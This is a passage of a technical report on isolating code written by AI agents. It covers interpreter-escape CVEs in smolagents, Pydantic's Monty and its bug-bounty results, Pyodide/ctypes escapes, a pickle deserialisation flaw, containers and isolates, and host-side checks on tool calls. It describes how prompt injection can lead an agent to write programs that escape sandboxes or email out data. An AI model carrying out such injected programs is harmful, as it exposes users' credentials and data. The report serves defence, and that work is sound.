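VulDB's rating of the harm looks too low. Eric-z reports that an attacker can run arbitrary commands on the host. On an unprotected machine, those commands could read the agent's credentials, change its files or shut it down. Raising only the confidentiality, integrity and availability ratings from limited to high would increase VulDB's version 3 score from 6.3 to 8.8.

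Code that escapes a restricted interpreter gains authority it did not have if the interpreter is intended as a security boundary. When the interpreter is only a convenience inside the host process, the code already had the host's permissions.

Scorers also disagreed about CVE-2025-5120. GitLab gave it 10, using the same assumptions as Tenable. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), added to a database of Python advisories more than a year after the fix, lists 9.9. A separate OSV record for the same flaw lists 7.6, which is also JFrog's score for CVE-2025-9959.

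#### What an attack requires

An outside attacker usually can't send a program directly to LocalPythonExecutor, and must first either control the model or use prompt injection to make it write the harmful program. JFrog states that prompt injection is needed. The severity scores of 10 are based on the assumption that no user has to do anything. This fits an agent that reads incoming email by itself, but not one that acts only when its owner asks it to open a particular document.

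The demonstrations for CVE-2025-9959 and CVE-2026-4963 run a prepared program in the interpreter instead of having a model write one. They show that the program works, but not how often a model would write it. Eric-z argues that models would easily produce the variants that use "with" statements and text conversion, because the programs are short and look like natural Python. That is plausible, but Eric-z reports no tests with a model. Williams used a model, which followed the requests only some of the time.

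Public records show no known attacks using these flaws. In the record for CVE-2026-4963, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists a proof of concept but no active exploitation. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) reproduces CISA's assessment of that earlier flaw, and the assessment lists no exploitation at all. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting smolagents package* (2025) lists only a proof of concept for CVE-2025-5120.

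EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, gives similarly low figures of about 0.6% for CVE-2026-4963, 0.3% for CVE-2025-9959 and 0.2% for CVE-2025-5120. These estimates may understate the risk, because an attack hidden in a web page and carried out by the victim's own agent could leave little for outside observers to detect.

A single score can't describe the risk for every agent. The flaws matter very little to a developer who uses a trusted model to analyse trusted files. But when an agent reads strangers' messages on a machine with valuable credentials, the interpreter adds little protection once an injection succeeds, so 8.8 is a more realistic score than 2.1.

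### Hugging Face's changing position

Early descriptions made the interpreter sound safer than it was. At launch, The Decoder wrote that developers could run code locally in "a secure Python interpreter" or in a sandboxed environment. Josh Merrill of IBM's security testing team found a way to run code through the new library, and in *Smoltalk* he thanked Hugging Face's smolagents team for its cooperation and fast fix.

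In March 2025, Hugging Face announced, under the title "Safer Local Python Execution", that its interpreter now inspected returned values. It listed blocking unauthorised file and network access among the immediate benefits, but warned that local execution is "NEVER 100% safe" and recommended a remote sandbox for agents in production. When it announced version 1.21.0 in August, it said that "dunder calls are blocked!" but added that the interpreter was still not fully isolated.

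These warnings still let developers think of the interpreter as a slightly imperfect sandbox. NVD's July 2025 description of CVE-2025-5120 calls the interpreter a "core security boundary intended to isolate untrusted code". By May 2026, Hugging Face had rejected that idea. The project description in *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026) states that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox", that programs can bypass it, and that developers must not use it as a security boundary.

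The new wording is more accurate and follows the advice Stinner gave after abandoning pysandbox. It also gives Hugging Face less reason to treat each new escape as an urgent vulnerability, if the interpreter was never meant to confine hostile code. Hugging Face has not given this as its reason for leaving CVE-2026-4963 without an announced fix.

The software's defaults still do not reflect the warning. The first example in Roucher's project description creates a CodeAgent with a web search tool and does not specify an executor, so the agent runs its programs in LocalPythonExecutor by default while its model processes untrusted text from the web.

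## Interpreters that start with no access: Monty and WebAssembly

LocalPythonExecutor gives programs Python's real objects, so its developers have to find and close every path from an ordinary value to something dangerous. An alternative is to build an interpreter that handles calculation, loops and data but contains no code for opening files, connecting to a network or starting processes. A program can then do these things only if the host provides a way, so R, the set of effects a program can cause without a tool, is close to empty from the start.

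In 2026, Pydantic, a company known for its Python data-validation library, released Monty, an interpreter it built on this principle. Other developers compile an existing Python interpreter to WebAssembly and run it in a virtual machine that has no access of its own.

### How Monty runs a program

Pydantic wrote Monty from scratch in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and used no code from CPython, the standard Python interpreter. Monty parses the program, can type-check it against the functions the host offers, then compiles it to its own bytecode and runs that.

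In the program that reminds customers about late invoices, the host supplies list_invoices and send_email. Monty runs the program until it reaches list_invoices, which isn't defined inside the interpreter, then pauses and passes the function's name and arguments to the host. The host runs its own function with its full permissions and returns the 200 records. At the first late invoice, Monty pauses again and passes the host the actual address, subject and text of the email. The program pauses 13 times, and each time the host can apply its policy P(t, a) to real values.

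During a pause the host can also save the program's whole state, which takes a few kilobytes. A manager could then approve an email the next morning, and a different machine could resume the program. However, Pydantic's *Security Model* warns that Monty does not authenticate these snapshots. A tampered snapshot can crash the process or request host functions, so the host has to store them safely or sign them.

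File access works through the same pauses. When a program calls open, the interpreter stops and returns a description of the operation, which a separate component on the host handles. By default, this component does nothing. If a developer mounts a directory, the component carries out every operation relative to that directory, so a path containing ".." can't lead out of it. By default, a program can access only the system clock and the operating system's source of random numbers, and the developer can replace both.

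The paths that undermined LocalPythonExecutor are missing here. A program may import os, but os.getenv only sends the host a request, which the host can refuse. The send_email function has no \_\_globals\_\_ attribute leading to the developer's access keys. If a developer passes in a whole object, the program can use only the attributes and methods the developer listed, and the list starts empty.

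Pydantic says Monty ensures that a program reaches only what the host gave it, but can't ensure that those things are safe.

### What Monty leaves out

At launch, Monty had no classes, match statements or "with" statements, and only four modules of the standard library. The reminder program would have failed on its first line because datetime was missing. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*, the documentation for a hosted version, now lists support for match statements, dataclasses (simple classes for holding data) and modules such as json, re and datetime. Programs still can't install third-party packages, and Pydantic has said they probably never will. The agent that Wang and colleagues trained to fit regressions and draw charts would need a tool for each of those tasks in Monty.

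Missing syntax matters less to a model than to a human programmer. Willison points out in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* that a model can read an error about unsupported classes and rewrite the program without them.

Pydantic's October 2026 benchmark supports this for tasks that consist mainly of tool calls. It compared structured calls with code in 5,276 runs, using eight models and five apps, and ran all the code in Monty. On long tasks, seven of the eight models succeeded more often with code, and the eighth scored 100% both ways. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate rose from 83% to 100%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 14% to 58%. All eight used 9% to 70% fewer tokens with code. The benchmark doesn't show how the two approaches compare on work that depends on packages such as pandas.

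A developer can make a library available by wrapping it in host functions, but this can reopen the security holes that Monty closes. In one of the launch post's examples, an agent collects prices from websites with the function open_page. As printed, the function uses a browser on the host to open any address the program supplies. An injected program could presumably use it to visit a company's internal pages, the same danger as in CVE-2026-2654. Pydantic's security documentation warns against writing this kind of function without checking the address.

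### The first bounty and the flaw it exposed

Pydantic labelled Monty experimental from the start and hoped to justify dropping the label by paying people to break into it. Colvin (2026) announced the first round in *Hack Monty* on 20 April 2026. Anyone could send Python code to a public server that had no protection beyond Monty. The first person to read a secret file or environment variable through a flaw in Monty would earn $5,000. A flaw in the server's code could earn a smaller amount, and crashing Monty earned nothing. The rules forbade flooding the service, deceiving staff and planting vulnerabilities in any codebase.

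In less than 48 hours, an attack ran code on the server and read the environment variable. Hewitt (2026), in *Hack Monty*, a post-mortem published on 7 May, credits Owen Kwan of Veria Labs with the first report of such an attack.

Kwan's attack didn't follow references between Python objects to a forbidden module. It corrupted the interpreter's memory, which took two mistakes in combination.

One mistake was in the garbage collector, which frees the memory of objects that a program can no longer use. Monty's collector starts from a set of known objects, called roots, follows every reference from them, and frees whatever it doesn't reach. The roots didn't include a list while it was being sorted, so the collector could free the list while the sorting code was still using it. The program could then put its own data in the same place. This is a use-after-free, a classic way to make a program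 run an attacker's code.

The other mistake was in Monty's "unsafe" code, where some of Rust's checks are switched off. Rust's rules make it awkward to change one object in a group that refer to each other, so Pydantic wrote its own mechanism for this in unsafe code. That mechanism relied on an object never changing its type, and the faulty collector broke this assumption. Hewitt argues that without the unsafe code, the collector's mistake would almost certainly have caused crashes or wrong results instead of giving an attacker control.

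Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw by adding to the roots every object that the unsafe code depends on. An advantage of building up from nothing is that the bug was a departure from the design, so the developers could correct it without changing what programs may do. Stinner's fixes to pysandbox, in contrast, gradually made that sandbox useless.

Stinner's warning that a single bug is enough still applies. Rust confines the most dangerous code to a few unsafe blocks, which reviewers can study closely, while pysandbox depended on the whole Python core. But Kwan's attack also needed a mistake in the collector, so reviewing the unsafe blocks alone might not have revealed it. Hewitt acknowledges that the collector's design still doesn't guarantee a complete set of roots.

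#### The mistake in the file layer

Participants found a second problem, outside the interpreter. The demonstration server gave programs a pretend file system, and files written during one request were still there in the next. Someone wrote a file to the path where the secret was supposed to be, and several others then read it and thought they had won. Colvin traced the problem to OSAccess, the component that provides such file systems, and admitted he had designed its interface so badly that "I misused it". Pydantic paid $300 to Stanislav Fort of AISLE, who was the first to identify the weakness.

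The mistake leaked no real secrets, but in a service with several customers it could have let one customer's agent read another's files, even with the interpreter working correctly. Monty's design leaves access control to the code that handles the interpreter's requests, and even Monty's own developers made a mistake in that code.

### The later rounds

| Round | Dates in 2026 | Full prize | Outcome |
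|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 20 April | $5,000 | Environment variable read within 48 hours |
| 2 | 30 May to August | $10,000 | No escape, no bounty paid |
| 3 | August | Up to $20,000 | No result announced on Pydantic's product page |

The second round kept the same two secrets. Prefect, which makes a framework for MCP servers, and Hugging Face co-sponsored it (Colvin, 2026, *Hack Monty 2*). Both use Monty in their own products. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that participants found crashes, gaps in the resource limits and differences from standard Python, but nothing that crossed the boundary.

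For the third round, Pydantic put Monty behind a remote service and extended the rules to include partial payments for crashing the server and payments for reaching files outside a mounted directory. Under the rules in Pydantic's *Hack Monty*, each session had at most 10 MiB of memory and five seconds of execution, and there was no second sandbox behind the interpreter. The round ran through August. Pydantic's later product page mentions the round but gives no results. Pydantic now runs a continuous bounty for reported vulnerabilities.

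These rounds are better evidence than Hugging Face's statement that it saw no damage from its local interpreter, because participants were trying to break in and had a reason to report success. Hewitt cites more than a million attacks in the first round and only one vulnerability. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the server counted requests, many of which may have been trivial, and Kwan succeeded in under two days.

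The second round lasted about two months, which makes it stronger evidence. However, Monty has since gained many language features and a new protocol for communicating with the host, and these may have introduced new flaws. The third round tested that newer version, so its result would be the most useful to developers, but it has not been reported.

### Worker processes and start-up time

At launch, Monty ran inside the host's process. By August 2026, Pydantic had moved each session into a separate worker process, so a crash ends the worker but not the agent. Workers start with an empty environment, so the kind of secret Kwan read is no longer in the interpreter's memory.

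Monty adds no operating-system restrictions to these workers. An attacker who took one over could therefore open any files or connections the user's account allows, as in the PraisonAI case. Monty also reuses each worker for up to 1,000 sessions by default, so a compromised worker could expose later users' data. Pydantic advises using a new worker for each session when users don't trust each other.

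Monty limits memory and running time more thoroughly than LocalPythonExecutor does. For example, it blocks an attempt to build a trillion-character string before allocating any memory for it. For *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code examine the version current in May, and Claude Code found that missing features and resources generally produced clean errors. But Monty checks the time only at certain points in a program, and local installations have no outer time limit unless the developer sets one.

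Speed is one of Monty's main selling points. The launch post reported 4.5 microseconds to run a short program, or 4.8 milliseconds with type checking. Separate processes are slower, and Pydantic's *Monty* gives newer measurements:

| Where the code runs | New sandbox | Ten commands in an existing sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, local worker | 0.80 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Monty, remote service | 1.70 ms | 4.90 ms |
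| Python in WebAssembly (wasmtime) | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container, local | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Remote sandboxing service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

The comparison favours Monty in two ways. Its workers are already running when timing starts, while every other sandbox starts from nothing. In the last column, only Monty keeps variables between commands, so the others repeat all earlier commands each time and run 55 in total instead of ten. The others could keep variables too, as the Docker executor in smolagents does by using a Jupyter kernel. Without these two advantages, Monty would probably still be fastest, but by a smaller margin.

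### Putting a whole interpreter inside WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a low-level instruction format that browsers have run for nearly a decade. The software that runs it gives each module its own block of memory and stops the module from reading or writing outside it. A module can't call the operating system directly and can only call functions that the surrounding program supplies.

This lets developers keep an existing interpreter and treat all of it as untrusted, in line with Stinner's advice to run Python inside a sandbox rather than build a sandbox inside Python. A use-after-free like the one in Monty would corrupt only the module's own memory. The attacker could then call the supplied functions with any arguments, but to escape the sandbox would need another flaw, in one of those functions or in the WebAssembly software.

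Simon Willison, who develops the open-source data tool Datasette, built a small version of this in June 2026. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes how it combines wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly, with MicroPython, a compact Python made for microcontrollers. The compiled interpreter is 362 KB. To keep variables between actions, MicroPython runs a loop that calls a host function to get the next piece of code, executes it and reports back. A coding agent wrote 78 lines of C that let programs call the host functions the developer selects. Wasmtime limits memory directly and limits running time with "fuel", a budget of operations. Willison set the budget at 20 million but isn't confident that this is right.

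Willison argues that even a fatal flaw in the C code could at worst make the WebAssembly program fail. This claim is reasonable for the host's memory, but a compromised interpreter could still misuse the host functions, so those functions have to check their arguments. The sandbox has had little outside testing. Willison challenged GPT-5.5 to break out and it failed, but that is much weaker evidence than a public bounty would provide. Willison recommends the package only to people willing to take a significant risk.

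### Pyodide and the bridge to JavaScript

MicroPython includes only a small part of the standard library. Pyodide is the full CPython compiled to WebAssembly, and it supports packages such as numpy and pandas. It runs inside a JavaScript program, in a browser or on a server under Node.js or Deno.

CPython needs an operating system, so Emscripten, which compiles it to WebAssembly, generates JavaScript to imitate one. Emscripten also supplies functions that take text from inside the WebAssembly module and run it as JavaScript outside. Any Python program that can call those functions can leave the sandbox without breaking WebAssembly's memory isolation.

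Tokarev and Pearl (2026), in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, found such a route in all seven products they tested, and presented the results at the security conference DEF CON on 7 August. Although the interpreter was inside a virtual machine, the developers had again blocked only selected Python modules or functions, and none had accounted for ctypes, a standard module for calling C functions. Programs could use it to reach what Emscripten had exported.

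| Product | JavaScript host | Severity score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n (workflow automation) | Node.js | 9.9 | Moved Python to a separate runner |
| Terrarium (sandbox for generated code) | Node.js | 9.3 | Archived, with this flaw unpatched |
| Grist (spreadsheets) | Node.js | 9.1 | Moved to Deno |
| smolagents | Deno | 8.3 | Removed the WebAssembly executor |
| langchain-sandbox | Deno | None | Archived |
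| stlite (desktop apps) | Node.js, if enabled | None | No change |
| cibuildwheel (software builds) | Node.js | None | No change |

The harm an escape can do depends on the JavaScript host. Under Node.js, the escaped code usually has all the powers of the surrounding process. Deno has separate permissions for files, the network and running other programs, so it can limit the damage, but only if the developer grants few of them. Grist's new set-up, for example, still allows access to environment variables. In langchain-sandbox, Tokarev and Pearl also reached a command function that Deno's permission for starting programs didn't cover.

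They recommend removing ctypes and the unneeded Emscripten functions, and running the whole JavaScript host in a separate process or container with few permissions. The makers of stlite and cibuildwheel replied that whoever deploys their software is responsible for isolating it. That position is defensible for stlite, which normally runs code written by the application's own developer, but less so for a product sold as a sandbox.

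### Why smolagents dropped its WebAssembly executor

In version 1.20.0, Hugging Face added the WasmExecutor, which ran Pyodide in Deno. It announced the executor as secure execution with "no host access", but called it a first version with known limitations. In September 2025, JFrog recommended that developers use it instead of the local interpreter.

Hugging Face removed the executor in May 2026. Version 1.25.0, released on 14 May, still included it, with default Deno permissions that Hugging Face described as the minimum needed. The reference for version 1.26.0, released on 29 May, no longer lists it. Tokarev and Pearl date the removal to May in one passage and to "early 2026" in another, and the two releases support May.

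The likely reason is the escape they reported, now CVE-2026-10613. By default, the executor allowed Deno to start other programs so that agents could run tools. Code that escaped from Pyodide into Deno could therefore run commands on the host. Tokarev and Pearl list the removal among the results of their disclosure, and the dates fit. Developers who followed JFrog's advice had replaced one interpreter that attackers could bypass with another.

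The second Monty bounty opened the day after version 1.26.0 came out, with Hugging Face as a sponsor. Hugging Face uses Monty to run model-written code in its MCP server.

### Whether an embedded interpreter is enough

Pydantic titled its launch post "you probably don't need a full sandbox". Prefect, explaining why it was helping to pay for the second bounty, wrote that for an embedded interpreter "a sandbox escape is a host compromise".

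Pydantic makes a good case that some agents need little access to the machine they run on. A program that filters invoices and sends reminders doesn't need a file system or a package manager. Monty also installs like any other Python package, without a container system or cloud account. This matters for security because developers who find containers too much trouble often keep their framework's default, and Monty is a far better default than LocalPythonExecutor. For coding agents that install packages and run build tools, however, Pydantic recommends a container or virtual machine.

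The argument from speed is weaker. In the launch post's example, an agent using code took 9.1 seconds to compare the weather in two cities. Starting a Docker container would have added 0.2 seconds, or about 2%. Start-up time matters when a service runs thousands of short programs, but a user waiting for a model would hardly notice it.

Prefect warned about what happens if the interpreter fails, and the first bounty showed that it realistically could. Pydantic's later products address this risk. Its remote service runs the interpreter on a separate machine from the agent, so an escape reaches only the machine running Monty, and the commercial version adds isolation by the operating system. Pydantic reports that a new remote session and ten commands take 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 locally.

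Embedding Monty is therefore sensible when the agent reads trusted data or the host holds nothing worth stealing. The invoice agent reads customers' comments on a machine with a database password, so its developer should run Monty on a separate machine or inside a container that holds no credentials. The developer must still check each call to send_email, because Monty passes the call to the host whether it sends a reminder or an email to an attacker.

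## Running agent code in containers and virtual machines

A container or virtual machine confines the whole process that runs the program, instead of checking individual Python operations. The program can use ordinary Python and packages, and if it gains access to the os module, it can reach only the sandbox's own files, processes and network connections. How well this protects the host depends on what enforces the boundary, what the developer puts inside the sandbox, and how results leave it.

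### What an attacker has to break

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

A container is a group of ordinary processes with a separate view of files, processes and network connections. The kernel maintains this separation, limits the processes' memory and processor time, and can refuse some of their system calls. But every container on a machine uses the host's kernel, so hostile code can escape through a flaw in any system call it is still allowed to make. A careless developer can also let it escape without such a flaw, for example by sharing a writable folder that holds the agent's own source code.

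A virtual machine has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor, with help from the processor, gives that kernel its own memory and virtual devices such as a disk and a network card. Hostile code that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine, and must exploit another flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices to reach the host. Small virtual machines built for short programs leave out most of these devices, so an attacker has less code to exploit.

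An isolate is an instance of the JavaScript engine V8 with its own block of memory. Many isolates can share one process. V8 gives a program in an isolate no direct way to make system calls, so an attacker needs a flaw in V8 that lets the program reach memory outside the isolate.

| Boundary | Shared with other programs | What hostile code must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The kernel, the container software or a careless configuration |
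| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | The hypervisor or its virtual devices, often after the machine's own kernel |
| Isolate | The process and the host's kernel | V8, then any restrictions on the process |

Isolates are the weakest of these boundaries if V8 is the only defence. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta promote isolates for Cloudflare but acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors.

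Cloudflare therefore adds a second layer of protection. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, the process that holds the isolates has an empty file system and no network access. It can communicate only with other processes on the same machine, which check its requests. An ordinary container can't be restricted this tightly, because it has to read its program from disk to start it. Cloudflare also installs V8 security patches in under 24 hours and never runs a free customer's code in the same process as an enterprise customer's. A developer who runs V8 on their own server has to provide such protections themselves.

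Isolates that share a process can also leak data to one another. Schwarzl and Pedersen describe in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* how one isolate read another's memory at up to 12 bits per second on Cloudflare's production systems. Cloudflare has since protected those systems against this attack. One of the newer defences gives isolates different hardware keys for their memory. Corry and Gupta estimate in *Safe in the sandbox* that randomly assigned keys stop about 92% of attempts to read another isolate's data, and they describe an arrangement of keys that fully blocks one common type of attack.

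### Two ways to use a sandbox with smolagents

Version 1.26.0 of smolagents has four remote executors. One uses a Docker container, by default on the developer's own machine, and the others use the hosted services E2B, Modal and Blaxel. A developer can send only the generated programs to the sandbox or run the entire agent there. Hugging Face described both arrangements in its April 2025 guide.

Sending only the programs to the sandbox takes one extra setting when creating the agent. The agent loop stays on the host, which calls the model with its own credentials. At the start of each run, the host copies the agent's state to the sandbox. It then sends the sandbox each program the model writes and receives the output.

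The tools run inside the sandbox too, because the program calls them as ordinary Python functions. In the invoice task, the sandbox would need to hold the mail server's password and have a network route to that server for send_email to work. The host would receive the program's output but no separate request for each email, so it couldn't apply its policy P(t, a) to the 12 addresses. This is a serious limitation for any agent whose tools do more than calculate.

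It also explains why multi-agent systems failed in this arrangement. An agent managed by another would run in the sandbox like a tool, without the credentials it needs to call a model.

Hugging Face's solution was to install smolagents in the sandbox and run all the agents there. The developer passes in the model provider's access token as an environment variable, and the host receives only printed text. This allows managed agents to work, but the generated programs run in the same sandbox as the token. Hugging Face's example doesn't specify an executor for the agents inside the sandbox, so they use LocalPythonExecutor. A program that bypassed that executor's checks, by any of the routes described earlier, could read the token.

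| | Only the generated code in the sandbox | The whole agent in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and model calls | Host | Sandbox |
| Model credentials | Host | Sandbox |
| Tools and any passwords they need | Sandbox | Sandbox |
| Results | The host decodes returned values | The host receives printed text |
| Network access needed | Whatever the tools need | The same, plus the model provider |
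| Multi-agent systems | Not supported in April 2025 | Supported |

The Docker version of the second arrangement runs programs as a user with very few permissions, removes the special privileges that Linux can grant to a process, and limits the container to 512 MB of memory, half a processor and 100 processes. However, it leaves Docker's normal network access in place, and the token is in the container. Hugging Face lists "Use environment variables for secrets" among its best practices. That keeps a secret out of the source code, but any program that can read the process's environment can read the secret.

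For a single agent, the first arrangement is better because it keeps the model credentials away from generated code. If a developer needs several agents, a token that has a low spending limit and expires after the task would reduce the damage from a leak.

### When the results attack the host

A sandbox has to return results to the host, so the host code that reads them is part of the security boundary. For more than a year, this code in smolagents defeated the purpose of the remote executors.

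The executors exchanged values using pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include function calls. This lets pickle store almost any Python object, but reading a pickle from an attacker can also run the attacker's code.

In the invoice task, an injected program might take full control of the container. It would find no useful files there, but it could return a malicious pickle instead of a normal result. When the host loaded the pickle, it would run the attacker's code with its own permissions, so the attacker wouldn't need a flaw in Docker, the kernel or a hypervisor.

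Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) made the flaw public on 18 December 2025. Zero Day Initiative, which buys and discloses reports of software flaws, had submitted it to a bounty programme nine days earlier. The flaw, first known as ZDI-CAN-28312, is now CVE-2025-14931. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-543* (2026) lists it with the maximum severity score of 10. As with the interpreter flaws, an outside attacker would usually have to inject instructions into the model first. That requirement offers little reassurance, because a remote executor is supposed to contain hostile code running in the sandbox.

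Published lists of the affected versions differ. MITRE's *CVE-2025-14931* lists only version 1.22.0, while OSV lists everything up to 1.23.0. Aikido (2026) reports that 1.24.0 was also vulnerable and that Hugging Face fixed the flaw in 1.25.0, released in May 2026, five months after the disclosure. Developers should treat 1.25.0 as the first safe version. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* for that release also confirms the new default.

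By default, the executors now exchange only JSON. Reading JSON produces data such as numbers, text and lists, and never calls a function the sender chose. Each message starts with a prefix that identifies its format, and the host rejects older messages without one. A program gets an error if it tries to return an object that smolagents can't safely convert to JSON.

Developers who need such objects can set allow_pickle to True. The executor then tries JSON first and uses pickle, with a warning, only when JSON fails. This limits the use of pickle in harmless programs, but malicious code could presumably label its message as pickle from the start. Hugging Face therefore advises using the setting only with a fully trusted execution environment, which rules it out for most agents that need a sandbox.

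JSON fixes only the decoding step. A returned string can still contain a database command that causes harm if the host pastes it into a query, or an injected instruction that the model will read as part of its next observation.

### Anthropic's container

Anthropic and Cloudflare keep the developer's tools outside the sandbox and send each call back to the host. This avoids the main limitation of the remote executors in smolagents, because the sandbox needs neither the mail server's password nor network access to it.

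In Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the model's Python program runs in a Linux container on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic, the container has one processor, 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and no internet access. It includes common packages such as pandas, but programs can't install others. If hostile code escaped the container, it would reach Anthropic's infrastructure first, not the developer's machine.

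The developer marks each tool that programs may call. When a program calls one, it pauses while the host runs the tool with its own credentials and returns the result as text. The model requests unmarked tools directly, so the developer could mark list_invoices but not send_email.

A host shouldn't rely on that marking as a security control. Anthropic says the model "is guided" to follow it, so a host that must stop programs from calling send_email should check the label that shows who made each request. Programmatic calls also don't work with Anthropic's strict mode for tool arguments, so the host has to validate the arguments itself.

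The program waits about four minutes for each result and then receives a timeout error. That is long enough for a database query, but not for a manager who takes an hour to approve an email. The program can't call tools offered through Anthropic's MCP connector or Anthropic's tools for controlling a computer or browser.

Results from outside sources can also carry code into the container, so Anthropic warns developers to validate them. If a program in the container runs a result as code, the attacker's code runs there without the attacker having to persuade the model to write it.

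Each request gets a new container unless the developer asks to reuse one. Reuse preserves files and Python variables, which is convenient within a task, but it also preserves anything a hostile program left behind. A developer should therefore never reuse a container for a different customer. Anthropic may keep a container's data for up to 30 days and excludes the feature from its zero-retention arrangements. The 200 invoice records would stay out of the model's context but could remain on Anthropic's servers for a month.

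### Cloudflare's isolates

Code Mode runs each program in a new isolate. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes the system's three parts. An executor runs the JavaScript and keeps no state. Connectors on the host's side hold the credentials and contact outside services. A runtime between them intercepts every call before the connector acts on it, so it can record the call or ask for approval. Varda and Pai had already planned for this separation in their 2025 post, where the agent framework handles connections and authorisation independently of the generated code.

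The program can use standard JavaScript, but it cannot access the host's credentials or the functions that server-side JavaScript normally offers for files and processes. Direct network requests fail by default.

That default comes from Code Mode's executor and does not apply to the underlying service. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers*, the documentation for that service, explains that a new isolate inherits its parent's network access unless the developer specifies otherwise, which usually means access to the whole public internet. A developer who builds directly on the service and forgets this setting therefore gives generated code open network access.

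Cloudflare's *Egress control* says the most secure option is to block internet access and give the program specific functions instead. If the program needs an ordinary web library, the developer can send all its requests through a gateway that inspects them and adds any access keys, so the program never has the keys. But Varda and colleagues warn that filtering web requests is difficult, because the gateway has to account for everything each request might do. They find it easier to write a small interface that offers only the permitted operations.

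Code Mode also handles slow approvals differently from Anthropic. When a program reaches a call that needs approval, the runtime saves the call and stops the program. After a person approves, the runtime reruns the program from the beginning in a new isolate. It supplies the recorded results of earlier calls instead of repeating them, makes the approved call and continues. If each of the 12 reminders needed separate approval, the program would run 13 times but send each email only once.

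This works only if the program makes the same calls with the same arguments every time it runs. A JavaScript version of the invoice program could easily break that rule, because each email states how many days late the invoice is. If a manager approved an email the next morning, the program would calculate 42 days instead of 41, and the runtime would stop it with an error. Cloudflare offers a function that records values such as the current date for later runs. The rule is inconvenient, but it ensures that the email the program sends is the one the manager approved.

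Code Mode can also undo completed calls when the developer has written a reverse operation for them. For example, it could restore a changed record, but not recall an email a customer has already read.

### What isolation costs

Start-up time depends heavily on the product. Varda and colleagues, who sell isolates, say that one starts within a few milliseconds and needs only a few megabytes, compared with hundreds of each for a container. Pydantic measured 195 milliseconds for Docker, which is consistent with their figure for containers. Lumenize's *Running untrusted code on Cloudflare* gives a start-up time of two to three seconds for Cloudflare's Linux virtual machines. Sandboxes with their own kernels can start faster than that. *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide, lists a service that starts such sandboxes in under 90 milliseconds.

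Slow starts can also affect security. Varda and colleagues point out that developers may keep containers running to avoid the delay and reuse them for several tasks.

Both systems described above are cheap. The last row of this table assumes 100,000 programs a month, each run once, briefly, in a new sandbox.

| | Anthropic's container | Cloudflare's isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Python and shell commands | JavaScript, or Python with a slower start |
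| Memory | 5 GiB | 128 MB |
| Time limit | 90 seconds for each block of Python | 30 seconds by default |
| Included each month | 1,550 hours | 1,000 isolates |
| Price after that | $0.05 per hour, with a five-minute minimum | $0.002 per isolate |
| 100,000 short programs | About $339 | About $198 |

Cloudflare also requires a paid plan and charges for requests and processor time beyond an allowance. Anthropic waives its charge when the request includes its current web search or web fetch tools. Either way, a short program costs less than half a cent. Varda and colleagues say that $0.002 is typically negligible compared with the cost of having a model write the program, so price is rarely a good reason to run it without isolation.

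For developers who run their own sandbox, the larger burden is the work involved. Hugging Face lists setting resource limits, updating base images and removing abandoned containers among their duties. Keeping tools outside the sandbox, as Anthropic and Cloudflare do, also requires a way to pass calls and results across the boundary. Anthropic describes this option as "complex to build and maintain". Running the model's code directly in the developer's application is a quick alternative, but it has no such boundary, and Anthropic suggests it only where the application can safely run arbitrary code.

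These sandboxes also limit what developers can do. A program in Anthropic's container can't download a missing package, and tools can return only text to it, not images or documents. Cloudflare's isolates have 128 MB of memory, which is too little for large data sets. The data-analysis agent that Wang and colleagues trained would suit Anthropic's container fairly well, but a coding agent that installs packages needs a sandbox that its developer controls.

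### What a perfect sandbox leaves open

If the sandbox has no flaws but the hostile comment in the invoice records still reaches the model, the attacker can write the program but can't get it out of the sandbox.

The program can still use everything the developer put in the sandbox. It can read all 200 invoice records, because the task requires them. If the whole agent runs in the sandbox, the program may also be able to read the model provider's token and use it to spend the company's money. If a gateway adds the keys to requests instead, the program can't copy them, but it can still make any request the gateway accepts.

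Any open network route can carry data out. A developer might allow access to a single website so that the agent can look up exchange rates or download packages. If that site also lets strangers upload files or post messages, the agent's code can leave data there for an attacker to collect. Closing the network entirely, as Anthropic does and as Code Mode does by default, removes this route.

The program can still call its tools. As in the earlier comparison, it can email the 200 records to the attacker unless the host blocks the call.

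## Controlling the tool calls that code makes

To stop a sandboxed program from emailing the 200 invoice records to the attacker, the host has to check each tool call as the program makes it. The existing policy on send_email isn't enough, because it allows any customer as a recipient.

### A policy inside the host function

The host can apply its policy P(t, a) to a program's tool calls as strictly as to structured calls if the program can only request a tool, which code outside its process then runs. The host receives the final values of the arguments, however the program computed them. Monty's host functions work this way, as do the tool calls that Anthropic's and Cloudflare's sandboxes pass back to the host.

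The check can also use facts that the program doesn't control. This version of send_email looks up the invoice and remembers earlier calls:

```python
sent = set()

def send_email(to, subject, body):
    inv = find_invoice(subject)   # from the host's own database
    if inv is None or to != inv["email"] or days_late(inv) <= 30:
        raise PermissionError("No reminder is due")
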